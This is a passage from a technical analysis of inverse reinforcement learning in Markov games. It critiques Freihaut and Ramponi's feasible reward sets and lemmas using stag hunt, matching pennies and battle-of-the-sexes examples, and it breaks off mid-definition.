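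Q_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − A_i(s, a) · 1[only i deviates] for every joint action a.

The proof that every feasible reward satisfies this equation sets A_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − Q_i(s, a) for all joint actions. This works if agent i is the only one deviating. If another agent deviates, the factor 1[…] is 0 and removes A_i, so the equation becomes Q_i(s, a) = V_i(s), which the equilibrium condition does not imply. For (stag, hare), A_1 = 3 − 0 = 3, but the factor is 0, so the equation becomes 0 = 3, which is false. The lemma also requires A_i ≥ 0, but this definition makes A_i negative when agent i would benefit from another agent's deviation.

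Lemma C.2 does not have this problem because it averages agent i's gain from each action over the other agents' equilibrium policies. With a pure equilibrium, it therefore restricts rewards only for joint actions in which the other agents do not deviate. The simplest repair is to apply the formula of Lemma C.4 to those joint actions alone and leave all other rewards free, which is equivalent to adding F_i. The NeurIPS 2025 version contains Lemma C.4 without this correction.

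Because it lacks this term, the published formula misses almost all of the feasible set. With one state and two players who have ten actions each, a player's reward function has 100 entries, but the formula has only ten adjustable numbers per player, one V and nine A's. The rewards it generates form a ten-dimensional subset of a 100-dimensional set.

The published formula also produces unusual rewards. Each hunter gets his equilibrium payoff, which is the highest he can get, unless he alone deviates, so both hunting hare is always an equilibrium. If each player has ten actions, all 81 joint actions in which both deviate are equilibria too. The formula never produces a game like the dominance game, which has only one equilibrium.

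The definition of the feasible set and any results that use only that definition are unaffected. But Freihaut and Ramponi use Lemma C.4 to work out how many samples an observer of a pure equilibrium needs. The section on the grid world covers whether that bound still holds.

### Two players in two states

In the two-state example, actions also affect the future. There are now two players, and γ is still 0.5. In state x, each player can move or stay, and they go to state y only if both move. In y, each can play a or b, and they remain in y whatever they do. The observer sees both players move in x and play a in y.

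Player 1's reward function has eight numbers, one for each of the four joint actions in each state. If player 1 stays in x while player 2 moves, both remain in x, so deviating alone has the same effect as in the one-agent example. The two inequalities are therefore the same, with player 2's equilibrium action written after player 1's action:

- In y, R_1(y, b, a) ≤ R_1(y, a, a).
- In x, R_1(x, stay, move) ≤ 0.5 · (R_1(x, move, move) + R_1(y, a, a)).

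With one agent, they applied to four numbers. Now there are eight, and neither inequality includes the four that describe player 2 staying in x or playing b in y. The next table gives those four arbitrary values. Its last column shows the rewards that Lemma C.4 would require for the same V_1 and A_1.

| State, player 1, player 2 | Reward R_1 | Action value Q_1 | Term | R_1 by Lemma C.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
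| x, move, move (played) | 0 | 3 | none | 0 |
| x, stay, move | 1 | 2.5 | A = 0.5 | 1 |
| x, move, stay | 0 | 1.5 | F = −1.5 | 1.5 |
| x, stay, stay | 1 | 2.5 | F = −0.5 | 1.5 |
| y, a, a (played) | 3 | 6 | none | 3 |
| y, b, a | 1 | 4 | A = 2 | 1 |
| y, a, b | 5 | 8 | F = 2 | 3 |
| y, b, b | 4 | 7 | F = 1 | 3 |

Two of the F values are positive, which means player 1 would prefer player 2 to play b. Player 2 still plays a because its policy depends on its own rewards.

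As in the one-agent example, player 1 moves even though staying has a higher immediate reward. Freihaut and Ramponi informally summarize the constraint as R_1(s, e_1(s), b) ≥ R_1(s, a, b), where b is player 2's equilibrium action. This inequality compares immediate rewards instead of action values. That is correct for one-shot games, but here it would wrongly exclude the rewards in the table.

The transition rule therefore affects what the observer can infer, even when the observed play is the same. Suppose the players leave x as soon as either of them moves. Player 1 can then stay and still reach y, because player 2 moves, so the condition in x becomes R_1(x, stay, move) ≤ R_1(x, move, move). The rewards in the table violate this condition because 1 > 0, so a player with these rewards would stay and let the other move.

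Under the original rule, both players staying in x forever may also be an equilibrium. A player who moves alone does not leave x, so player 1 has no reason to try if

R_1(x, move, stay) ≤ R_1(x, stay, stay).

Both of these numbers are free. With the values in the table, and the same rewards for player 2, the condition holds and each player gets 2 by staying, less than the 3 they would get by moving together. If R_1(x, stay, stay) were −1, staying would no longer be an equilibrium, but the observed play would look the same. A single agent with rewards of 0 for moving, 1 for staying and 3 for playing a would never stay, because it could move on its own.

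### The same conditions as a matrix

The formula generates feasible rewards. To check a given reward function, or to search the set with an optimisation program, it is more convenient to have the inequalities themselves. Freihaut and Ramponi write them in matrix form, extending to any number of agents a test that Lin, Adams and Beling had given for two. List agent i's rewards for all states and joint actions in one long column R_i. The observed policies are a Nash equilibrium if and only if

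(π − π̃)(I − γPπ)⁻¹ R_i ≥ 0

for every agent i and every action that could replace its equilibrium action. Here I is the identity matrix, P averages over next states, and π averages over joint actions according to the observed policies. π̃ does the same after replacing agent i's action with the alternative. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R_i is the column of action values Q_i, so each row of the condition subtracts the value of a deviation from the value of the equilibrium action.

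For player 1 in the two-state example, the two deviations give these coefficients on the eight rewards.

| Reward | Staying alone in x | Playing b alone in y |
|---|---|---|
| x, move, move | 0.5 | 0 |
| x, stay, move | −1 | 0 |
| x, move, stay | 0 | 0 |
| x, stay, stay | 0 | 0 |
| y, a, a | 0.5 | 1 |
| y, b, a | 0 | −1 |
| y, a, b | 0 | 0 |
| y, b, b | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each column by the rewards and adding the results gives 0.5 for staying and 2 for playing b, the same two A values as before. The four free rewards have zeros in both columns, so their values don't affect the test. The test does not use Lemma C.4 and also works for mixed equilibria.

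Liu and Lin start from a game of the same size, with two states and two actions per player, in which the players' choices are noisy. One policy of the rival then gives two equations for the eight payoffs of the player being identified. Equations are more informative than inequalities, but two are too few to determine eight payoffs.

### Counting the constraints

In general, a pure equilibrium gives agent i one inequality for each state and each action it avoids. Writing |A_i| for the number of agent i's actions and Π|A_j| for the number of joint actions, that is

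|S|(|A_i| − 1) inequalities on |S| · Π|A_j| rewards.

Of these rewards, |S|(Π|A_j| − |A_i|) do not appear in any inequality. Adding another agent multiplies the number of rewards but adds no inequalities for agent i.

By comparison, a single controller chooses the whole joint action to maximise one reward function. The controller could have switched to any other joint action, so each alternative gives one inequality per state, for a total of |S|(Π|A_j| − 1). With one state and ten actions per agent, the counts are as follows.

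| | Inequalities | Rewards | Rewards in no inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two players | 9 | 100 | 90 |
| Controller of two agents | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| One of three players | 9 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Controller of three agents | 999 | 1,000 | 0 |

The controller's extra inequalities are valid only if someone could change several agents' actions at once. Suppose both hunters hunt hare, for a reward of 1, although both hunting stag would give them 3. They stay with hare because neither can gain by switching to stag alone. An observer who thinks a single controller directs them would conclude that the reward for both hunting hare is at least as high as the reward for both hunting stag. This inequality excludes the hunters' true reward.

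We can also measure the evidence by the share of all reward functions it excludes. Suppose a player's 100 rewards are independent random draws between −1 and 1. The player's nine inequalities require the equilibrium entry to be the largest of ten, so one reward function in ten satisfies them. The controller's 99 inequalities require it to be the largest of 100, so one in 100 satisfies them. One in 100 pairs of reward functions satisfies both players' inequalities, but each pair has 200 unknown numbers instead of 100.

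The feasible sets of different pure equilibria can overlap even without ties, and some games lie in none of them, whereas a single agent's feasible sets cover all rewards and overlap only at ties. In the random two-player game, each of the 100 joint actions is an equilibrium with probability 1 in 100, so there is one pure equilibrium on average, but the number varies from game to game. With two actions per player, three quarters of random games have exactly one pure equilibrium, an eighth have two and an eighth have none. The stag hunt lies in two feasible sets, one for both players hunting stag and one for both hunting hare.

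### When the players' rewards are linked

Hunter 2's inequality helps to find hunter 1's payoffs only if the observer knows how the two reward functions are related.

Suppose the hunters always split their catch equally, so that R_1 = R_2. Hunter 2's inequality then also applies to hunter 1's payoffs, so R_1(stag, stag) ≥ R_1(stag, hare) as well. Two of the four payoffs now cannot exceed R_1(stag, stag). The equal split rules out the mismatch game, in which the hunters' payoffs differ, but not the dominance game. If a single controller chose both actions to maximize the same reward, the reward would also have to satisfy R_1(stag, stag) ≥ R_1(hare, hare), which independent hunters' rewards need not satisfy. With ten actions each, a shared reward has 100 values and must satisfy 18 inequalities, but 81 of the values appear in none of them.

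In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the number of conditions is the same, but the inequality for player 2's deviations is reversed when written in terms of player 1's payoffs. Player 2 must not gain by deviating alone, so player 1 must not lose from that deviation, which means F_1 ≥ 0 whenever only player 2 deviates. Barbara and colleagues describe the zero-sum feasible set as the part of the general one in which the two payoff tables are negatives of each other.

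Knowing only that the game is symmetric, meaning that R_2(a, b) = R_1(b, a), helps the observer less. Symmetry halves the number of unknown payoffs, but it makes hunter 2's inequality identical to hunter 1's, so it puts no further limits on hunter 1's payoffs. The dominance game and the mismatch game are both symmetric, so the observer still couldn't rule out either one.

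## Matching pennies: rewards that explain a mixed equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and pays 1 if they differ.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because the loser could always win by showing the other side of the coin. In its only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, and heads and tails then give each player the same average reward, 0.

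A player that randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it plays, just as a single agent that randomises must be. An observer can therefore infer equations about the player's rewards from mixed play, but only inequalities from pure play. These equations constrain payoffs averaged over the other players' actions, so they don't determine most of the individual payoffs.

### One equation per player

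Suppose an observer sees both players mix half and half but doesn't know the payoffs. Write player 1's payoffs as follows.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | a | b |
| Player 1: tails | c | d |

Heads gives player 1 (a + b)/2 on average and tails gives (c + d)/2. Player 1 plays both, so

a + b = c + d.

This is the only condition on player 1's payoffs. Likewise, player 2's average payoff must be the same in both columns of its own table. The following four tables for player 1 satisfy the equation.

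| What player 1 wants | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To match | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| To mismatch | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Player 2 to show heads | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| To match, and player 2 to show heads | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The equation excludes only tables that give player 1 a higher average reward for one side of the coin than for the other. The observer can pair any of player 1's feasible tables with any of player 2's. If both players want to match, they are playing a coordination game, which has two pure equilibria as well as the mixed one. So the observed play doesn't show whether the players are opponents or partners.

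An observer who models player 2 as part of the environment may learn even less. Lin and colleagues use as a benchmark a method of this kind in which player 1's reward depends only on its own action. Then a = b and c = d, so the equation makes all four payoffs equal and player 1 is indifferent between all outcomes.

### The formula for any equilibrium

The same reasoning gives the feasible set for any Markov game and any Nash equilibrium π, pure or mixed. A reward function R_i is feasible for agent i if and only if there are numbers V_i(s) and B_i(s, a) such that, for every state s and joint action a,

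R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) + B_i(s, a),

and, for every state s and every action a_i of agent i, the average

Σ_a_-i π_-i(a_-i | s) B_i(s, a_i, a_-i)

is 0 if agent i plays a_i with positive probability in s, and at most 0 if it never does.

To prove this, suppose first that R_i is feasible. Let V_i and Q_i be the agent's values under π, and set B_i = Q_i − V_i. The definition of Q_i gives the formula for R_i. The average of B_i over the others' play is agent i's gain from playing a_i once and then returning to its policy. As with a single agent, this gain can't be positive for any action, and it must be zero for the actions the agent plays.

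Conversely, suppose V_i and B_i meet the conditions. When everyone follows π, the B terms average to zero in every state, and the V terms cancel from one step to the next, as they do for a single agent. So V_i is the agent's value, and Q_i = V_i + B_i. No action gives an average gain above zero, so the agent cannot improve by changing only its own policy.

If the other agents play pure policies, the average has only one term. B_i then equals minus the loss A_i when agent i deviates alone, and the free number F_i when anyone else deviates. This is the formula for pure equilibria from the stag hunt.

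The condition on B_i is Lemma C.2 in the NeurIPS paper by Freihaut and Ramponi, which states it in terms of the advantage, Q_i − V_i. The lemma holds for mixed equilibria too. It can be used to check whether a given reward function satisfies the condition, and the formula also shows how to construct every reward function that does.

The matrix test also works unchanged. For the four payoffs a, b, c and d, the matrix has one row for each action player 1 could switch to.

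| Deviation | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always tails | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

Each row must give at least zero, and since one row is the negative of the other, both must give exactly zero. Similarly, in every mixed equilibrium, the rows for actions played with positive probability must give zero, because no row can be negative and the rows for a state add up to zero when weighted by the probabilities of their actions. The matrix test therefore implies the equalities of Lemma C.2, although it is written entirely with inequalities.

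### Unplayed actions and later rewards

Suppose player 1 could also pass, but never does. Passing gives it e if player 2 shows heads and f if player 2 shows tails. The condition is

(e + f)/2 ≤ (a + b)/2.

With the payoffs of matching pennies, the right-hand side is 0, so e = 5 and f = −6 are feasible. Passing would then give player 1 its highest payoff in the game whenever player 2 showed heads. Unlike in a pure equilibrium, the upper limit applies only to the average, so either payoff can be as high as we like if the other is low enough.

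If actions affect the future, the agent has to be indifferent in action values instead of immediate rewards. Suppose the players play for pennies in state x with γ = 0.5. If player 1 shows heads, they move to state y, where nobody has a choice and player 1 gets r in every round. If it shows tails, they stay in x. Write h for player 1's average immediate reward from heads and t for its average from tails. The value of y is r / (1 − 0.5) = 2r, so heads is worth h + r, and tails is worth t + 0.5 · V_1(x). Both must equal V_1(x), which gives V_1(x) = 2t and

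h + r = 2t.

For example, if r = 1 and t = 0, then h must be −1. Player 1 loses 1 on average by showing heads, but is still indifferent between heads and tails because heads leads to y.

### Whose probabilities matter

Now let player 2 show heads with probability q in the one-shot game. If player 1 plays both sides, its payoffs must satisfy q a + (1 − q) b = q c + (1 − q) d, or

q (a − c) = (1 − q)(d − b).

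Here a − c is player 1's gain from matching heads rather than mismatching, and d − b is its gain from matching tails. If q = 0.75, the gain from matching tails must be three times the gain from matching heads. The payoffs 1, −1, −1 and 1 are no longer feasible, because both gains are 2. Raising d to 5 makes the second gain 6, and heads and tails then each give player 1 an average payoff of 0.5.

Player 1's own probabilities don't appear in this equation. If player 1 shows heads 90% of the time against a player 2 who mixes half and half, the condition on player 1's payoffs is still a + b = c + d. The 90% is evidence about player 2's payoffs, not evidence that player 1 likes heads. Player 2 is indifferent only if it gains nine times as much from mismatching tails as from mismatching heads.

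In general, an agent's feasible set depends on the exact probabilities with which the others play, but only on the support of its own policy. In the example with state y, the condition h + r = 2t also holds however often player 1 shows heads, as long as it sometimes shows each side. The matrix test contains the agent's own probabilities, but changing them without changing the support gives equivalent conditions. An agent's exact probabilities therefore give the observer information only about the other agents' rewards, so with a single agent they add nothing beyond the support.

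### If the observer knows the game is zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, player 2's payoffs are the negatives of player 1's, so player 2's indifference also restricts a, b, c and d. With both players at one half, the two conditions are

a + b = c + d and a + c = b + d.

Adding the equations gives 2a = 2d, so a = d, and then b = c. So Player 1 gets one payoff whenever the coins match and another whenever they differ.

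The sign of a − b is still undetermined, so the observer can't tell which player wants to match. Reversing every payoff makes player 1 want to mismatch, but both players still mix half and half. The two payoffs may also be equal, in which case neither player cares whether they match.

A sign error does no damage while the rules stay the same, because the reversed game has the same equilibrium. But if player 1 could see player 2's coin before choosing, an agent trained on the reversed payoffs would mismatch and lose 1 every round, when it could have matched and won 1. One observation of player 1 against a predictable opponent could prevent this. If player 2 showed heads 60% of the time and player 1 responded by always showing heads, a could not be less than b. The section on noisy play covers what noise adds in zero-sum games.

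With other mixing probabilities, the zero-sum payoffs still have only two free numbers, provided each player has two actions and uses both. If player 1 mixes half and half and player 2 shows heads three quarters of the time, every solution has the form

a = v + k, b = v − 3k, c = v − k, d = v + 3k,

for some v and k of any sign. So the observer can determine the payoffs up to an added constant and a multiple, but not whether the multiple is positive or negative.

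Larger games leave the payoffs much less determined. If both players mix over all m of their actions, the equilibrium gives 2(m − 1) equations for m² payoffs. That leaves five free parameters when each player has three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, and 82 when each has ten.

For zero-sum Markov games, Lin and colleagues use the matrix test for player 1 and add player 2's rows with the inequality reversed. They also study a weaker assumption, an adversarial equilibrium, in which no player is hurt when the other deviates. In matching pennies, this assumption gives a = d and b = c for player 1 without requiring the game to be zero-sum. But it doesn't connect the two players' tables, so it allows a game in which both want to match.

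### Counting dimensions

Without any assumption linking the players, each action beyond the first in an agent's support turns one inequality into an equality. The dimension of agent i's feasible set is therefore

|S| · Π|A_j| − Σ_s (m_i(s) − 1),

where m_i(s) is the number of actions that agent i plays with positive probability in state s.

We can check the dimension by counting the free numbers in the formula. A reward function determines the values V_i and Q_i under the observed policies, so each feasible reward corresponds to exactly one choice of V_i and B_i. There are |S| numbers in V_i and |S| · Π|A_j| in B_i. Each action in the support imposes one equality on B_i, for a total of Σ_s m_i(s). Subtracting the number of equalities from the total count of numbers gives the dimension. The inequalities for unplayed actions don't lower it, because they bound B_i on only one side.

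In matching pennies, the dimension is 4 − 1 = 3 for each player. With one state and two players who have ten actions each, the counts for player 1 are as follows.

| Actions player 1 plays | Equalities | Inequalities | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 99 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 91 |

Even if an agent plays all ten actions, 91 of the 100 dimensions of its reward remain undetermined. Adding a third player with ten actions would leave 991 of 1,000 undetermined, because there would still be only nine equalities.

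By another measure, mixed play is far more informative than pure play. If we draw the payoffs at random, one table in ten satisfies the nine inequalities of a pure equilibrium, but the probability of satisfying even one of the exact equalities that a mixed equilibrium requires is zero. Mixed equilibria are not rare, since a quarter of random games with two actions per player have an equilibrium in which both players mix. But the mixing probabilities differ from game to game, so any particular pair of probabilities is an equilibrium in almost no games.

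### Why the 2024 formula fails

The first version of the paper by Freihaut and Ramponi, posted in November 2024, gave an explicit formula that was meant to cover mixed equilibria as well. Its Lemma 4.2 states that a reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) − A_i(s, a) · 1[π_i(a_i | s) = 0 and π_-i(a_-i | s) > 0].

The last factor is 1 only if agent i never plays its part of the joint action and the others sometimes play theirs. If agent i plays every action with positive probability, the factor is always 0 and the A term disappears. In a one-shot game, γ is also 0, so the formula reduces to R_i = V_i. It then allows only constant payoffs, which excludes matching pennies and gives a one-dimensional set instead of the correct three-dimensional one. With several states, it allows only reward-shaping terms, which make every joint policy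 an equilibrium.

The proof contains the same mistake as the later proof for pure equilibria. Wherever the factor is 0, the lemma requires Q_i = V_i. When both players show heads in matching pennies, this would require 1 = 0. Equilibrium requires only that player 1's *average* payoff from heads equal V_1, which it does because 1 and −1 average to 0.

The February 2025 revision and the NeurIPS version both restrict the explicit formula to pure equilibria. This removes the false claim about mixed play, but the formula still lacks a free term for pure play, and adding the B term corrects it for both kinds of play.

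### Estimating the set from observed frequencies

An observer usually has to estimate mixing probabilities from a limited number of rounds. Suppose player 2 shows heads in 53 of 100 rounds, although its true probability is one half. With q = 0.53, player 1's true payoffs average 0.06 for heads and −0.06 for tails. Because these averages differ, the estimated set excludes the true reward.

This will nearly always happen. The chance of exactly 50 heads in 100 rounds is about 8%, and the chance of exactly 5,000 in 10,000 is about 0.8%. So with more data, the estimated set becomes less likely to contain the true reward.

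But it does get closer to the true reward. With 53 heads, changing each payoff by 0.06 is enough to restore the equality, for example with a = 0.94, b = −1.06, c = −0.94 and d = 1.06. After 10,000 rounds, the typical error in q is 0.005, and a change of 0.01 is enough. The effect on play is also small. If a learner plays as player 2 and shows heads 53% of the time, player 1 can gain 0.06 per round by always showing heads.

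A natural remedy is to accept any reward under which the average payoffs of the actions player 1 plays differ by no more than some tolerance. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an error of e in the estimate of q changes the difference between heads and tails by at most 4e. After 100 rounds, the estimate is within about 0.1 of the true value 95% of the time, so the tolerance would have to be about 0.4. After 10,000 rounds, it could be 0.04. However, the observer then also accepts some false rewards, including every table whose payoffs all lie within the tolerance of one another.

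Mistakes about player 1's own support have different effects. An observer who misses a rarely played action writes an inequality where there should be an equality. This makes the feasible set too large but doesn't exclude the true reward. If player 1 plays an action once by accident, the observer writes an equality that may be false, which can exclude the true reward.

The error formula in the 2024 version contains no mixing probabilities, so it counts only mistakes about supports. By that analysis, errors in the estimated policies stop mattering once the observer knows which actions each player uses. After ten rounds of matching pennies, player 1 has shown both sides with probability 99.8%, but the typical error in player 2's estimated probability is still 0.16. For noisy play, the NeurIPS version does include the error in the opponent's estimated policy.

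More data also won't help if the players are only close to equilibrium. Suppose player 2 shows heads 53% of the time, and player 1 hasn't noticed and still plays heads and tails equally often. Even an observer who knew both probabilities exactly would exclude player 1's true payoffs, because they make heads slightly better than tails and player 1 plays both.

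## Battle of the sexes: new equilibria under a recovered reward

In battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers a concert and player 2 prefers a film. Freihaut and Ramponi turn this one-shot game into a Markov game to measure how much harm a feasible reward can do.

In the paper's Proposition 3.4, an observer who knows the equilibrium exactly picks any non-constant reward from the feasible set, and new players then learn an equilibrium for that reward. According to the proposition, there is a true game in which the new players' Nash gap is of order 1/(1 − γ). The proof, in the appendix under Theorem D.1, uses the game below.

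### The true game

Only the players' choice in state s0 matters. It takes them to one of three other states, where they stay forever and their actions don't affect their rewards. Each cell lists player 1's choice or reward first, then player 2's.

| Choices in s0 | Reward in s0 | Next state | Reward in every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| concert, concert | 3, 2 | s1 | 1, 1 |
| film, film | 2, 3 | s3 | 1, 1 |
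| concert, film | 0, 0 | s2 | 0, 0 |
| film, concert | 0, 0 | s2 | 0, 0 |

A reward of 1 in every later round is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 if γ = 0.9. Adding this to the reward in s0 gives each player's total.

| | Player 2: concert | Player 2: film |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: concert | 12, 11 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: film | 0, 0 | 11, 12 |

Going to the concert together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the film together. In a third, mixed equilibrium, player 1 picks the concert with probability 12/23 and player 2 picks it with probability 11/23. They often go to different events, and each gets only about 5.7 on average. The observer sees both players go to the concert.

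### The recovered reward

The proof then supposes that the observer recovers the following reward.

| Choices in s0 | Reward in s0 | Reward in every later round | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| concert, concert | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 11, 11 |
| concert, film | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | 8, 11 |
| film, concert | 2, −1 | 1, 1 | 11, 8 |
| film, film | −2, −2 | −1, −1 | −11, −11 |

This reward is feasible. If player 1 goes to the film while player 2 goes to the concert, player 1 gets 2 now and 1 in every later round, the same as if player 1 had gone to the concert. So player 1 gains nothing by switching, and the same is true for player 2.

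But both mismatches are now equilibria as well. If player 1 is at the concert and player 2 is at the film, player 1 would fall from 8 to −11 by switching, and player 2 would get 11 either way. With the roles reversed, player 2 would fall from 8 to −11 and player 1 is indifferent. Going to the film together is no longer an equilibrium, because either player could go from −11 to 8 by switching to the concert.

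As in the stag hunt, the new equilibria come from payoffs that the observed play leaves free, here player 1's totals when player 2 goes to the film and player 2's when player 1 does. (The faulty formula in Lemma C.4 would exclude this reward, since it would require player 1's total for going to the concert alone to be 11 rather than 8. The paper's own proof therefore relies on a reward that its explicit formula rules out.)

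### The gap in the true game

New players who learn from the recovered reward may settle on going to different events. In the true game, they then both get nothing, and the Nash gap depends on which player went to which event.

- If each is at their own favourite event, either could gain 2 + γ/(1 − γ) by joining the other. At γ = 0.9, the gap is 11.
- If each is at the other's favourite event, either could gain 3 + γ/(1 − γ) by switching. At γ = 0.9, the gap is 12.

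The gap grows like 1/(1 − γ) because one choice in s0 decides whether the players get 1 or 0 in every later round. The larger gap is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 102 at γ = 0.99. If rewards are bounded, no gap can grow faster than this, since total returns grow at the same rate.

Totals in this game range from 0 to 3 + γ/(1 − γ), so a player in the worse mismatch forgoes the full amount available. This is true even at γ = 0, where the gap is only 3, so the result is bad regardless of how fast the gap grows.

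How often this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Learners who always found the observed equilibrium would have no gap. The proof assumes that the learners are equally likely to reach each of the three pure equilibria of the recovered game, which gives an expected gap of at least 2 / (3(1 − γ)), or 6.7 at γ = 0.9. The exact gaps at that γ are 0, 11 and 12, which average 7.7. The recovered game also has infinitely many mixed equilibria, because any pair of policies is an equilibrium as long as one player is certain to go to the concert. Their gaps range from 0 to 12.

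When a game has several equilibria, the Nash condition does not determine which one the players will reach. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and it remains even under the true reward. If the players train separately, and player 1 prepares for the concert equilibrium while player 2 prepares for the film equilibrium, they go to different events and the gap is 11. Proposition 3.4 avoids this problem by assuming that the learners reach an equilibrium of the recovered game together.

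### Would the same reward harm a single agent?

Freihaut and Ramponi contrast games with single-agent problems, in which all policies that are optimal for a reward have the same value under that reward. As the two-state example showed, the values of these policies can differ under another reward.

The reward used in the proof could therefore harm a single agent too. Suppose player 2 always goes to the concert, so that player 1 faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Under the recovered reward, the concert and the film are both worth 11 to player 1, so both are optimal. Under the true reward, the concert is worth 12 and the film 0. A single agent that learned from the recovered reward could choose the film and lose 12, as much as the players lose in the worse mismatch. The proposition excludes constant rewards, but the recovered reward isn't constant, so the exclusion doesn't prevent this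 loss.

Strict preferences, which exclude ties, leave a single agent with only one optimal policy, but they don't rule out new equilibria in a game.

As with the hunters' two animals, a mismatch between two events can be an equilibrium only through a tie, but with three events it needs no tie. Add a dinner, which in the true game gives both players 1 now and 1 in every later round if they go together. Any mismatch still gives them nothing. The observer again sees both go to the concert, and recovers a reward that gives both players

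- 1 if both go to the concert,
- 1 if player 1 goes to the film and player 2 goes to the dinner,
- 0 for everything else, including all later rounds.

Both outcomes with a reward of 1 are equilibria, and in each, either player would strictly lose by switching. Yet if the new players settle on the outcome where player 1 goes to the film and player 2 goes to dinner, player 2 could gain 12 in the true game by going to the film instead. The observer cannot detect this problem, because observing an equilibrium gives no comparison between the observed play and an outcome in which both players do something else.

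### A feasible reward with no gap

As worded, Proposition 3.4 applies to any algorithm that picks a non-constant feasible reward, but the proof only gives one example of a harmful reward. Other feasible rewards for the same game are harmless.

Give each player a reward of 1 for taking its own observed action and 0 for any other action, whatever the other player does:

R̂_i(s, a) = 1[a_i = e_i(s)].

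This reward is not constant, and it is feasible because a player who deviates loses 1 in that round and gains nothing later. Each player's observed action is also the best one against anything the other player might do, so the observed play is the only equilibrium. Learners who reach an equilibrium must therefore reproduce the observed play, and their gap in the true game is 0.

The same reward works for any number of players, any transition rule and any true reward, as long as the observed equilibrium is pure. An algorithm that always picks this reward therefore has no gap whenever the expert is pure, as it is in the proof. So the example shows that the feasible set contains very harmful rewards, but not that every way of choosing from the set leads to one.

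An earlier result by Fu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their method recovers a reward for each player separately, and that reward does not depend on what the other players do. They proved that, in one-shot games, the policies learned from these rewards are close to an equilibrium of the true game if the single-agent method reproduces each expert's return accurately. With N players and a method accurate to within ε for every reward in a broad class, no player can gain more than 2Nε by deviating. For two players and ε = 0.1, that bound is 0.4.

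This guarantee covers the battle of the sexes, because only the choice in s0 matters and the table of totals can serve as the payoffs of a one-shot game. In Markov games where players influence each other's transitions, Fu and colleagues proved only that the observed play is approximately an equilibrium under the recovered reward. This result does not rule out harmful new equilibria, but it does not imply that every algorithm produces them.

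### What the safe reward costs

The own-action reward has a gap of 0 because it restates the policy. It is the multi-agent counterpart of the single-agent reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, and it transfers no better than a copy of the observed behaviour.

Suppose player 1 gets a new partner who always goes to the film. Under the true reward, player 1 should go too, for a total of 11. A learner with the own-action reward would still go to the concert and get 0. Fu and colleagues make the same criticism of their own rewards, which can reproduce the experts' behaviour without showing how a player would respond to someone new. They therefore propose a stricter test: whatever the other players do, the best return a player can get under the recovered reward must be close to the best return under the true reward.

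In their conclusion, Freihaut and Ramponi suggest designing an algorithm that guarantees the observed equilibrium is the only one under the recovered reward. The own-action reward already meets this requirement. Uniqueness protects learners who play the original game, but an algorithm that aims only for uniqueness could return a reward that contains no information about what the players want from each other.

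An observer who cares only about the original game may not need a reward. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut et al., 2025) gives two algorithms that learn an approximate equilibrium by querying the experts. With a routine that computes best responses, the number of queries grows like 1/ε⁴, where ε is the largest gain from deviating that the observer will accept. Without the routine, it grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 256.

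Copying can also fail if the observer has seen only the states that the experts visit. The own-action reward avoids this problem because it uses the expert's action in every state. When a copy is made from recordings, its actions in unvisited states are guesses, and a player who deviates may be able to steer the game into those states. *Matching Multiple Experts*, a 2026 paper on imitation in Markov games, gives examples in which even a copy that exactly matches the experts' recorded behaviour can be exploited. The paper proves a better guarantee for experts with dominant strategies, meaning that each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. The battle of the sexes has no dominant strategies, since each player's best choice depends on where the other goes.

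### The numerical check

Freihaut and Ramponi also tested the game by simulation. In each of 10,000 runs, they computed an equilibrium of the true game and picked a reward that made it feasible. They then listed the equilibria of the recovered game, chose one at random and measured how much a player could gain by deviating from it in the true game.

A bar chart shows the average number of new equilibria and the average Nash gap, on axes that end at 2. The paper doesn't give the exact values, the discount factor or the exact rule for picking a reward, so the chart supports only rough conclusions. A pure mismatch has a gap of at least 11 at γ = 0.9. If the experiment used that discount factor, an average gap of at most 2 means fewer than one run in five ended in a pure mismatch.

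The missing rule matters more than the missing numbers. Suppose the observer sees both players go to the concert and draws each player's four totals independently at random, keeping only draws that make that outcome an equilibrium. Ties then have probability zero, so the players going to different events is never an equilibrium. In a quarter of the draws, going to the film together is also an equilibrium, but it isn't new because the true game has it too. The only new equilibrium in those draws is a mixed one, so the average is 0.25 new equilibria per run, none of them pure.

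A rule that tends to produce ties would give many more equilibria, and optimisation programs often produce ties when they return a corner of the feasible set. Starting from the mixed equilibrium, which the solver may also return, would also give many more. As in matching pennies, a player's indifference is consistent with wanting either to meet the other player or to avoid them. If the recovered reward makes both players want to avoid each other, both mismatches become strict equilibria. The averages therefore depend on the rule and the starting equilibria, and another rule could give quite different averages from the same feasible sets.

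### Requiring a reward to explain every equilibrium

As a remedy, Freihaut and Ramponi propose a smaller feasible set. In their Definition 3.5, a reward has to explain all the equilibria of the true game instead of only the observed one. It is feasible if

V_i(s; π) > V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i)

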